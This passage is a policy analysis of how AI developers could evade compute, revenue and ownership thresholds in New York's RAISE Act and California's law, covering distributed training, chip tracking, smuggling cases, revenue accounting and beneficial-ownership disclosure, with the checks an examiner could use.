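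The $3.8 billion figure also depends on a 16-chip reporting threshold that nobody has enacted. California and New York have no reporting threshold for clusters. Over the same 740 days, a developer at a single site would need only about 4,000 H100s to perform 10^26 operations, and the hardware would cost about $200 million at Rahman's prices. The 16-chip threshold would therefore make concealment far more expensive, though not impossible.

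The estimates extend well beyond what has been tested. The largest published DiLoCo run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than 10^26. Rahman fitted his efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. He generally assumes that performance gets worse beyond the tested range, but he also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words of fresh training data and that every site finishes its work on time. More cautious values for dividing a model between sites roughly halve the estimate for 2,000 sites.

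He writes that the configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months, but this is hard to reconcile with his own table. The table lists the least hardware that reaches each target within the time limit. Six months is a quarter of that limit, so it should give about a quarter of the compute. The 34-site arrangement would then perform about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. A developer that wanted to finish in six months would need many more sites.

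### Rahman's countermeasures

Rahman recommends a chip registry with verified locations, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and a second, memory-based limit on clusters. He thinks a registry would work particularly well against distributed training, because its inefficiency forces the developer to acquire more chips.

Every cluster threshold so far measures only speed, a weakness that the memory limit addresses. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so a site using them can hold a larger model. Rahman would require registration above 1,280 gigabytes. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. It would do little against the 10^26 run at the top of his table, because the cheapest arrangement for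 that run uses sites of 16 H100s, which are exactly at the limit and so would not have to register.

He cites the example of the United States and Russia, which carried out 18 inspections a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. Inspecting one computing site could reveal evidence of others in the same network. But newer versions of DiLoCo keep working after losing a site, so he advises inspecting the whole suspected network at once.

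### Decentralised training as an argument against thresholds

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional written shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, had already argued that this kind of training might make compute thresholds ineffective. It focused mainly on proposals to make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing to train a large model. It argued that anyone who wanted to avoid the check could work out how from the rule itself, by dividing the run into three or four pieces and keeping each one below the threshold.

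According to the article, nobody knew at the time whether a run could extend across data centres with different owners or different types of chip, or how many sites could take part. Research has since answered part of this. Rahman cites experiments that mixed chip types without harming the model, and Covenant-72B was trained over the internet by participants who didn't have to trust one another.

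The article is persuasive about thresholds that apply to a single facility or customer, but a threshold for the whole model applies to the combined total. Distributed training makes that total harder to discover, so the regulator needs a way to connect the sites, such as a shared owner, a bulk purchase of chips or an employee who has worked at several of them.

### Chip sales and location records

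*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends prioritising chip tracking over searches for secret data centres. A developer can split one training run across many buildings, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms produce the fast memory they need.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has used existing records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips would still be enough for ten clusters at the executive order's threshold.

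An examiner can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The buildings Epoch had identified housed only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites. Inspectors could visit known data centres now, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Future chips might prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Because a reply can't travel faster than light, the time it takes limits how far away the chip can be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers. Rahman adds that many chips already in use lack the firmware for these location checks and would stay outside the system until they are retired.

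Location records also don't show who is using a chip, and better hardware wouldn't change that. Someone on another continent can use a chip that is exactly where the records place it.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Checks on cloud customers address remote use of computing. Executive Order 14110 required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

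The fraction determines how many accounts a developer needs to avoid a warning. If the warning came at half of 10^26 operations, the four customers with 17 million chip-hours each would stay below it. A warning at a tenth, or about 7 million chip-hours, would flag all four. The developer would then need more than ten accounts, which would take more effort and leave more contracts and payments to find.

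But each provider sees only its own customers, so somebody has to combine the providers' warnings and recognise when several customers belong to one group. This is difficult if the customers are shell companies. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to check it.

### Power connections and satellite images

Large data centres need cooling equipment that is visible from above and a power supply that the local utility knows about. Both clues are weaker for smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need to reach 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilisation.

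| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10^26 | Visible cooling | Places with a similar power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about 10 megawatts) | 290 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines and some factories |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Up to 30,000 data centres |
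| 100 | 79 years | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses |

A single site that reaches 10^26 operations within a few months is therefore large enough to find, unless someone has made a major effort to hide it. A slower site can be smaller, so detection is less certain. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the classifier was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A developer that took 740 days to reach 10^26 operations with 4,000 chips would fall in that range.

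Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea technically feasible, though only in demanding conditions. It suggests that a data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain and to build in secret, but perhaps easier to detect afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest also looking for evidence from suppliers of the other specialised equipment that a data centre needs besides chips. Finding sites like these is a task for intelligence agencies, and a company that only wants to avoid a transparency report is unlikely to build a data centre under the sea.

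Images and power records also can't identify a tenant, so if a developer rents space in a well-known data centre, an examiner can see the building but learn nothing about the run.

### Limits on network connections

Rahman estimates that slowing connections to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of a distributed training run of 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But he rejects a cap on internet speeds, because it would affect every household and business, and a developer could easily pay for a faster line. Monitoring traffic doesn't look promising either. The sites he describes send less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American upload speed of 57. The developer could also encrypt the traffic, vary its pattern and send it through intermediaries.

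Limits on communication between chips work better inside data centres that inspectors already know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still send text to customers but couldn't efficiently exchange training updates with other groups. This would help prevent undeclared use of a declared cluster, but it wouldn't affect a site that nobody has found.

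### What exposed hidden chips in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence about hidden AI hardware comes from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Most of the cases below rest on allegations that no court has yet decided.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small Californian company called Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of sending $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The arrest came at least 21 months after the last alleged shipments. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes evidence drawn from ordinary paperwork: bank records, a purchase order for 27 servers, a packing list for Kuala Lumpur and an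 email telling a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

Singapore's prosecutors have charged an executive over 917 servers that two firms bought in 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The purchases averaged about 22 servers each. The charges came in autumn 2026, more than a year and a half after the last purchase.

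A larger case concerns Super Micro, an American server manufacturer. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including co-founder Wally Liaw, in connection with $2.5 billion of servers. They did not charge the company. Liaw denies the charges. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, has pleaded guilty.

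The indictment suggests that counting machines is not a reliable check. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had gone to China. Prosecutors also cite a December 2025 recording of Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the day before a government inspection. An inspector could make such deception harder by switching on a random sample of servers and having each chip sign a statement with its factory key, which an H100 can already do.

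The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how long uncertainty can last even after investigators know which company to examine. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed the following month, but that the authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

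Part of that business may have been legal. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed lawfully rented computing in Malaysia to the Chinese group Alibaba, and that some of the servers later went to Shanghai in breach of export controls. Finding the servers in Malaysia would not have shown an inspector what models, if any, Alibaba trained on them. Renting of this kind continues on a large scale. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* cites a New York Times report of another Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027, that will provide computing to a Chinese technology company.

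Where the evidence is public, it consists mainly of sales records, payments, messages and recordings. None of these reports credits a satellite image or a power meter. The reports cover only schemes that investigators found, so they can't show how long undetected ones last. Even the delays in the known cases would be too long to stop a training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs a month to reach 10^26 operations, and the developer could have finished and replaced the model before anyone brought charges.

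### How far the evidence applies to a well-known developer

A secret training run at a firm with thousands of staff would be much harder to hide than Earthmade's shipments, especially if insiders who report it are protected. A few people with a warehouse can move smuggled goods, but training a frontier model takes engineers, data suppliers, a finance department and usually a cloud contract. The company then has to use or sell the model, which gives more people a chance to ask where it came from.

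Smugglers and large developers also have different motives. Prosecutors allege that smugglers handled hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. A large developer that hides a training run from New York avoids filing some reports and a list of owners, and paying a share of the regulator's costs. It wouldn't spend $3.8 billion on scattered hardware, and accept a worse model, to avoid that. Rahman calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present, and expects scattered training to become attractive only if regulation starts to hold developers back. A ban on large training runs might have that effect.

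Size and reputation don't rule out deception. Super Micro is a listed company with its own compliance team, and the alleged scheme deceived that team as well as the government. Megaspeed belonged to Nvidia's partner programme. A small group inside a large developer, or a subsidiary in another country, could hide computing from head office in a similar way, and the company might file a false statement in good faith.

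The smuggling cases are more relevant to a little-known developer that buys through intermediaries and has few assets within a regulator's reach. A famous developer is more likely to use known chips without declaring it than to run a secret data centre. An examiner should therefore start with the company's cloud contracts, its affiliates' chip purchases and the work logs of clusters it has already disclosed, and turn to satellite images only if those records don't account for the models it sells.

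## How declared revenue can be lowered and checked

A developer that has used more than 10^26 operations is subject to the heavier duties in California and New York only if its revenue is also high enough. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, those duties apply if the developer and its affiliates "collectively" had "annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same amount and year, as Davis Polk points out. New York's text doesn't define "gross revenues" or name an accounting standard, so a developer near $500 million may be able to defend several different revenue figures.

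### What counts as gross revenue

The definition covers all revenue, whatever the developer sells and wherever it sells it. A supermarket chain with $600 million of grocery sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model. Relabelling AI income as income from another source therefore does not lower the total. Money that investors pay for shares is not revenue under any usual accounting standard.

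A developer can also lower its declared revenue for a given year through timing. Suppose it collects $560 million from customers in 2027, including $90 million for service that it will provide in 2028. US accounting rules (GAAP) treat the $90 million as deferred income, which is a debt to the customer until the developer provides the service. If nothing was deferred from 2026, revenue for 2027 is $470 million and the developer does not count as large in 2028. If revenue were measured by cash received, it would be $560 million and the developer would count as large. Deferral only moves revenue to a later year, so a growing company can delay being classed as large by about a year at most. A company can get the same result by starting a big contract in January instead of December, which is lawful avoidance.

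When a developer is paid in something other than cash, its revenue depends on how that payment is valued. Such deals matter in this industry because a developer's suppliers may also be its investors and customers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* describes this circular financing at Anthropic, which buys computing from Amazon and Google, two of its top shareholders. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a cloud company for $150 million in cash and computing credits with a face value of $150 million. Under GAAP, the credits count at fair value. If they are worth their face value, revenue is $300 million, but if the developer argues that they are worth only 60 percent of it, revenue is $240 million. GAAP also requires a company to deduct from revenue any amount it overpays a customer for goods or services, so a developer that wants to report less revenue can claim that it overpaid the cloud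 company for computing.

DIGIT could settle many of these points by rule. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable rulemaking power.

### Sales through a cloud partner

Declared revenue differs most when customers buy a model through a cloud company. Under GAAP, the seller that controls the service before the customer receives it is the principal, and it records the full price as revenue. An agent, which only arranges the sale, records only its fee. Accountants decide who has control by weighing several factors, none of which is decisive alone: which company is mainly responsible for delivering the service, which sets the price, and which loses money if capacity it has bought goes unused.

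Suppose customers pay $650 million for a developer's model through a cloud partner that keeps 30 percent, or $195 million. If the developer is the principal, its revenue is $650 million and the partner's fee is a cost. If the partner is the principal, the developer is in effect its supplier, and its revenue is only the $455 million that the partner passes on. The developer's profit is the same either way, but it counts as a large frontier developer only under the first method.

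More generally, if customers spend S and the partner keeps a share k, the lower figure is:

R = (1 − k) × S

With a 30 percent fee, customers can spend about $714 million before declared revenue reaches $500 million. If the partner keeps 80 percent, they can spend $2.5 billion.

The word "gross" helps the state when the partner is really an agent, because the developer has then deducted a selling cost from its own revenue. It helps much less when the partner is the principal, because the state would have to count another company's sales as the developer's. A developer could rewrite its contract so that the partner sets prices and is responsible to customers for the service. That would be avoidance, and the developer would give up some control of its business. Keeping the old contract and changing only the label would be much harder to defend.

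Anthropic records the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, citing The Information, says OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider for sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and so records only its share of them. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20 percent of its other revenue, but reports that revenue before the deduction. One company can therefore use both methods, depending on the contract.

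Semafor reports that OpenAI counts 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend through a partner, and that counting the full dollar would increase its annualized revenue by as much as $8 billion. At that rate, customers would be spending about $10 billion a year through partners, of which OpenAI counts $2 billion. These figures come from unnamed sources, and the share varies between partnerships.

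The evidence about Anthropic is better because the company has published accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, citing Anthropic's share-offering documents, reports that cloud partners bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Sales through these partners made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the partners' fees appear under sales and marketing costs, as they should if Anthropic is the principal.

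An unnamed source told Axios that counting only Anthropic's share would reduce its revenue by about 6 to 10 percent, but the published figures suggest a larger reduction. Fees to cloud companies and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Deducting $2.7 billion from revenue of $16.29 billion for that half would reduce it by about 17 percent. The source may have assumed that only some of the sales would change, or used older figures. If nearly all of the fees went to the cloud companies, they kept roughly 35 percent of what customers paid, so the 30 percent in the example is realistic.

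Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A low figure alone is therefore not evidence of concealment. An examiner would have more reason for suspicion if a developer reported $650 million to its investors but used a figure of $455 million to decide that it had no duties in New York.

### Which companies' revenue to add

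New York's act defines an affiliate as a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. The act doesn't define control, so a court could look to federal securities rules, whose wording the affiliate definition closely follows, or to New York's insurance law, which DIGIT's parent department enforces. Under the securities rules, control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or otherwise. The insurance law presumes control when someone holds 10 percent of the votes.

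The choice between the insurance presumption and the securities definition of control could decide whether a small laboratory with a rich backer is covered. Suppose the laboratory has sales of $60 million, and a technology group with sales of $200 billion holds 14 percent of its votes. Under the insurance presumption, the group's revenue makes the laboratory a large frontier developer unless the group can show that it has no control. Under the securities definition, the group's revenue counts only if the state proves that the group can direct the laboratory.

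Backers can also invest without receiving voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, though each investor can waive its own cap. These terms make no difference for Anthropic, whose own revenue is far above $500 million. But a smaller developer with similar terms could receive billions from a technology group and still leave the group's revenue out of its total. Checking whether the group really lacks control requires records of ownership and voting rights.

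Joint ventures can also fall outside the definition. If two large companies each own half of a laboratory and must agree on every important decision, neither can direct it alone. The laboratory could then argue that it has no affiliates and count only its own sales. The state could reply that the two companies control it together, but the act doesn't mention joint control.

Even when control is clear, the act doesn't specify how to add the revenues. Suppose a developer has revenue of $300 million, including $100 million in licence fees from a subsidiary. The subsidiary sells $280 million of services to the public. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $580 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one company, exclude the internal payment and give $480 million. The word "collectively" fits either method. Consolidation seems fairer, because otherwise payments within a group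 could push it over the threshold.

A group can also separate its laboratory from the rest of the business. If it gives the laboratory's shares to its own stockholders on 31 December 2027, the laboratory may have no affiliates the next day. The 2028 test uses revenue from 2027, when the group still controlled the laboratory, but New York's text doesn't specify whether to include the laboratory's 2027 affiliates or only those that remain. If the 2027 affiliates are included, the group's revenue still counts in the 2028 test. In either case, it stops counting from 2029 onward, unless one stockholder controls both companies or a contract leaves the old parent in control.

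### Developers that the test misses

Some developers escape the heavier duties without making any of these choices. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. If New York's test had applied throughout and Anthropic had no affiliates with large revenues, it would have become a large developer only on 1 January 2026. It earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, so its revenue would have been well above the threshold for more than six months before it counted as a large developer.

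A laboratory that sells little may never reach a revenue threshold for disclosure. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without a product on sale. Such a laboratory's accounts could be accurate, so investigating them would not bring it under the rule.

### What firms did at other size thresholds

To study whether firms stay small to avoid regulation, economists have compared the number of firms just below a threshold with the number just above it. In France, many labour rules begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) analysed records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the number of firms peaked sharply at 49 employees and dropped at 50. It fitted these numbers to a model in which better managers run larger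 firms, and estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. If wages don't fall easily, the estimated loss to the economy is 3.4 percent of GDP.

That interpretation holds only if firms that declare 49 employees really have 49. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and colleagues (2022) compared firms' declared headcounts with headcounts derived from payroll records. The peak at 49 was much smaller in the payroll records, and they concluded that most of the declared peak came from under-reporting. If so, many firms kept growing but declared too few employees, and the economic loss is smaller than the model implies. However, the two sources don't count part-time and temporary staff in exactly the same way, which could explain some of the difference.

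Some American firms have changed their real behaviour as well as their reports to stay below a regulatory threshold. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies must assess their financial controls and have an auditor examine them. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies with a reason to stay below that line with control firms. The companies with a reason to stay small invested less, paid out more cash and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also reported lower earnings and announced more bad news, both of which can lower a share price. The study doesn't measure how much of the total effect came from real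 shrinkage and how much from reporting. But a company can't simply declare a lower public float, because the market sets the share price.

Revenue is more like the French headcount, since the company calculates it, although an auditor usually checks the result. A developer with revenue of $520 million would have to give up at least $20 million of sales to shrink below the $500 million threshold. It would then avoid the cost of the heavier duties, including its share of DIGIT's budget, but nobody can be sure whether that saving would exceed the lost sales until DIGIT sets its charges. Choosing a favourable accounting method would cost the developer almost nothing, so it is the likelier response.

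An examiner has to check each AI developer's own records and can't look for a peak in the number of developers just below the revenue threshold. Such a peak can show up among French firms with about 50 employees because there are many of them, but there may be only one developer, or none, that has passed 10^26 operations and has revenue near $500 million.

### Accounts, bank statements and tax returns

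A check of declared revenue would naturally start with the developer's audited accounts, which state the accounting policy, the amount of deferred income and often a breakdown of revenue by type of sale. US law doesn't generally require private companies to publish accounts, but large investors and lenders usually insist on an audit, so a developer of this size probably has audited accounts. The auditor confirms that the accounts follow accounting rules, but gives no opinion on what New York's statute means. Auditors also tolerate small errors, often around half a percent to one percent of revenue. On revenue of $500 million, that is $2.5 million to $5 million, so an audit can't settle a dispute over a smaller amount.

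The accounts may cover the wrong period or the wrong companies. If a developer's financial year ends in June, the examiner has to calculate calendar-year revenue from quarterly figures. New York's test adds the revenues of separate companies owned by the same person, but there may be no consolidated accounts covering them.

An examiner can test declared revenue against bank statements with a simple equation:

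Cash from customers = revenue + increase in deferred income − increase in unpaid invoices

Suppose a developer declares revenue of $480 million. During the year, its deferred income rose by $60 million and its customers' unpaid invoices rose by $20 million, so it should have collected $520 million. If customers paid $560 million into its accounts, it has to explain the other $40 million, some of which might be sales tax.

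This test can't reveal which method a developer uses for partner sales, because the partner passes on the same cash in both cases. For the developer whose customers paid $650 million, the records would show:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud partner's billing statements | $650 million from customers, a $195 million fee and $455 million passed on | Which company was the principal |
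| Developer's bank statements | $455 million received | How much customers paid |
| Developer's accounts | $650 million of revenue and a $195 million cost, or $455 million of revenue | Whether the statute follows the accounts |
| Contract with the partner | Who sets the price and is responsible for the service | How much customers paid |

Together, the partner's statements and the contract are enough to resolve the question. Requesting information from the partner is also a form of third-party reporting, because the partner has less reason than the developer to lower the figure. Card processors hold similar records for direct subscriptions and report gross payments to the federal tax authority.

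Large customers may pay by bank transfer, outside any marketplace. Auditors commonly write to a company's customers to ask what they paid, and an examiner could do the same. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At a developer with similarly concentrated sales, an examiner could check about a quarter of revenue by writing to five customers.

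DIGIT could also compare declared revenue with the developer's federal corporate tax return, which begins with gross receipts. Filing a false return is a crime. But under tax rules, advance payments can count earlier than under GAAP, so an honest return may differ from the accounts. A group's consolidated return also generally includes only American companies in which the group holds at least 80 percent, so it omits some affiliates. Tax authorities keep returns confidential, so DIGIT would normally have to ask the developer for its copy.

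### Figures given to investors

A developer seeking investment wants its revenue to look high, so what it tells investors is a useful check on what it tells a regulator. According to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic's treatment of sales through Amazon and Google inflated its headline revenue. As a competitor, she had reason to make the accusation, but it shows that the leading companies have been arguing about who overstates revenue.

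An examiner has to be careful with headline revenue figures, which usually project recent sales over a full year. The Decoder describes the calculation as four weeks of revenue multiplied by 13, except that Anthropic multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12. Suppose a developer's revenue grows by 10 percent a month and reaches $60 million in December. It can truthfully announce annualized revenue of $720 million, although its revenue for the calendar year is only about $450 million. The calendar-year figure means it is not a large developer the following year, and the announcement doesn't contradict that.

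Stock-market filings give a developer's actual revenue for a past period. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares were due to begin trading. As a listed company, it must publish audited annual accounts, and its financial year matches the calendar year used in New York's test. Axios expects the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to release its correspondence with Anthropic, which should include the company's reasons for counting partner sales in full. DIGIT could compare those reasons with another developer's if that developer has similar contracts but reports only its share of those sales. The filing is still the company's own account, and according to its cover, the SEC has not judged its accuracy.

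OpenAI doesn't plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so outsiders can't yet compare its method with published accounts. They can search other companies' filings instead. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Many such mentions contain no revenue figure, and together they wouldn't add up to a total, but they identify investors, customers and suppliers whose records an examiner could request. A little-known developer with no listed partners would appear in far fewer filings, so DIGIT would depend much more on the accounts the developer chose to show it.

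## How ownership can be hidden and traced

The New York register will contain owners' names but not compute or revenue figures. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the duty to register among the differences between New York's law and California's.

The owners' names help to establish whether a developer belongs to a larger group, whose revenue then counts towards the $500 million threshold. They also show who may be able to control what the developer trains and access to its weights, which matters if an owner is a competitor or a foreign government. If a developer closes after an investigation and a similar company opens, shared owners suggest that the same business has continued.

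### What section 1428 requires

The statute on the New York State Senate's website requires a private developer to list every person or entity that "beneficially" owns 5 percent or more of it on the filing date or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only holders of 50 percent or more on the filing date.

The developer has to give names, but not the size of each stake, its voting rights or the holder's country. DIGIT can ask for these details on its form. The act doesn't define "beneficially own", "interest", "ultimate parent" or "publicly traded".

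An older New York law helps to interpret section 1428. New York State Senate's *Registration process* (2015), section 919 of the Labor Law, sets almost the same ownership test for professional employer organizations, which handle payroll and employment for other businesses. Section 1428 requires a list of former owners of "such owner or its predecessors", although it hasn't mentioned an owner before. Section 919 refers to the registering company at this point, so "such owner" probably means the developer. Section 919 also uses "own" where section 1428 uses "beneficially own". A court would probably give "beneficially" some effect and require the developer to name the person for whom a nominee holds shares.

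The public may be able to see the owners' names. When DIGIT publishes its list of registered developers, it has to withhold only their contact details. The act exempts incident reports and risk summaries from New York's public-records law, but not disclosure statements. A developer could still claim one of that law's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

### A stake divided into holdings of 4.9 percent

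Suppose an investor owns five companies that each buy 4.9 percent of a private developer. The investor beneficially owns the whole 24.5 percent, so the developer must list the investor, even though the share register names the five companies instead. If five unrelated investors each buy 4.9 percent for themselves, the developer doesn't have to list any of them.

The harder case is five investors who keep their own shares but agree to vote together. The New York State Senate's bill text defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so section 1428 would treat them as one owner with 24.5 percent. The act doesn't specify whether the developer should name the group or each of its members.

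Federal securities law has a similar rule. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who beneficially owns more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake to the SEC. If several people act as a group to acquire, hold or dispose of shares, the law treats them as one person and adds their holdings together. In *Morales v. Quintel Entertainment* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York held that the group's agreement could be informal and that circumstantial evidence could prove it.

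New York's definition is broader because it doesn't specify what the group must be acting together to do. Start-up investors commonly sign an agreement to vote for certain directors. Read literally, the act could make them all one group and require the developer to disclose even very small shareholders. A court would more likely limit the definition to people who work together to control the developer, but DIGIT could avoid the dispute by issuing a rule.

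The securities rule requires shareholders to report, and they know what they have agreed, whereas the New York law requires the developer to report, and it may know nothing about a private agreement between its investors. The developer could file an incomplete list in good faith unless it asks each investor to confirm who ultimately owns the shares and whether they have agreed to act with anyone else.

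The five-year rule makes dividing a stake just before the filing less useful, because an investor that cuts its stake from 6 percent to 4.9 percent the day before still belongs on the list of former owners.

### Funds, trusts and chains of companies

Investment funds separate the people who supply the money from those who control the shares. Suppose a fund owns 8 percent of a developer, and one client supplied 90 percent of the fund's money. The client has a 7.2 percent economic stake in the developer, but the fund's manager decides how to vote the shares and when to sell them. Under the SEC's definition, a beneficial owner is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell, so the manager qualifies and the client usually doesn't. If New York counted anyone who ultimately benefits from a stake, the client would qualify too.

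Section 1428 accepts "persons or entities", so a developer could argue that naming the fund is enough. The federal Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 is stricter on this point. It defines a beneficial owner as an individual who has substantial control of a company or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

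A chain of companies raises a similar problem. If someone owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 8 percent of the developer, multiplying the stakes gives 4.8 percent, just below New York's threshold. But that person can normally direct how the holding company votes all of its shares, so the SEC's definition counts the full 8 percent. New York's act doesn't specify which method to use.

In a trust, the trustee holds and votes the shares, the beneficiaries receive the income, and the person who created the trust may be able to cancel it and take the shares back. The SEC's rules treat someone who can do this within 60 days as a beneficial owner. A New York filing might name only the trustee, which could be a professional firm with no interest in the developer's business.

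The act is also unclear about stakes that foreign governments used to hold. Its definition of "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that a government isn't a person. Current owners can be "persons or entities", so a developer must still list a government that holds shares today. But the look-back refers only to "persons", so a developer could argue that it needn't name a government that sold its stake last year.

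### Control without shares

Someone can control a developer without owning any of it. Suppose a cloud company lends a laboratory $2 billion, supplies all its chips and has a contractual right to appoint four of its seven directors. The cloud company owns no shares in the laboratory, so it probably has no ownership "interest" and doesn't have to be named in the laboratory's disclosure statement. But it may well be an affiliate whose revenue makes the laboratory a large frontier developer.

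A draft national AI statute by Dean W. Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, defines control more fully. Control includes owning or controlling 25 percent of the votes, having the right to appoint most of the governing body, and any other "controlling influence". The cloud company would qualify through its four directors. Ball uses the definition to identify affiliates, but a regulator could also use it to ask developers who controls them.

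A contract may also give someone a veto over new models or the budget. A veto doesn't let its holder choose what the developer does, so it may not count as control even under a broad definition. An examiner would have to read the contract to learn how much influence it gives.

### A developer under a listed parent

Suppose a founder owns 45 percent of a private developer, a foreign technology group owns 30 percent, a fund owns 15 percent and employees hold small stakes. The first three belong on the developer's list of owners. The shareholders then exchange their shares for the same percentages of a publicly traded company, which becomes the developer's only direct owner. If the 50 percent rule applies, the new list contains only the parent, although the same shareholders hold the same economic stakes. The statement no longer has to include former owners either.

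The state could object that the developer's own shares still aren't publicly traded, so it remains a "privately or closely held company" and the 5 percent rule applies. That would put the founder, the foreign group and the fund on the list of former owners for five years. The developer probably has the better argument, because the 50 percent rule expressly covers developers with a publicly traded parent and would give them no relief if they also had to file the longer list.

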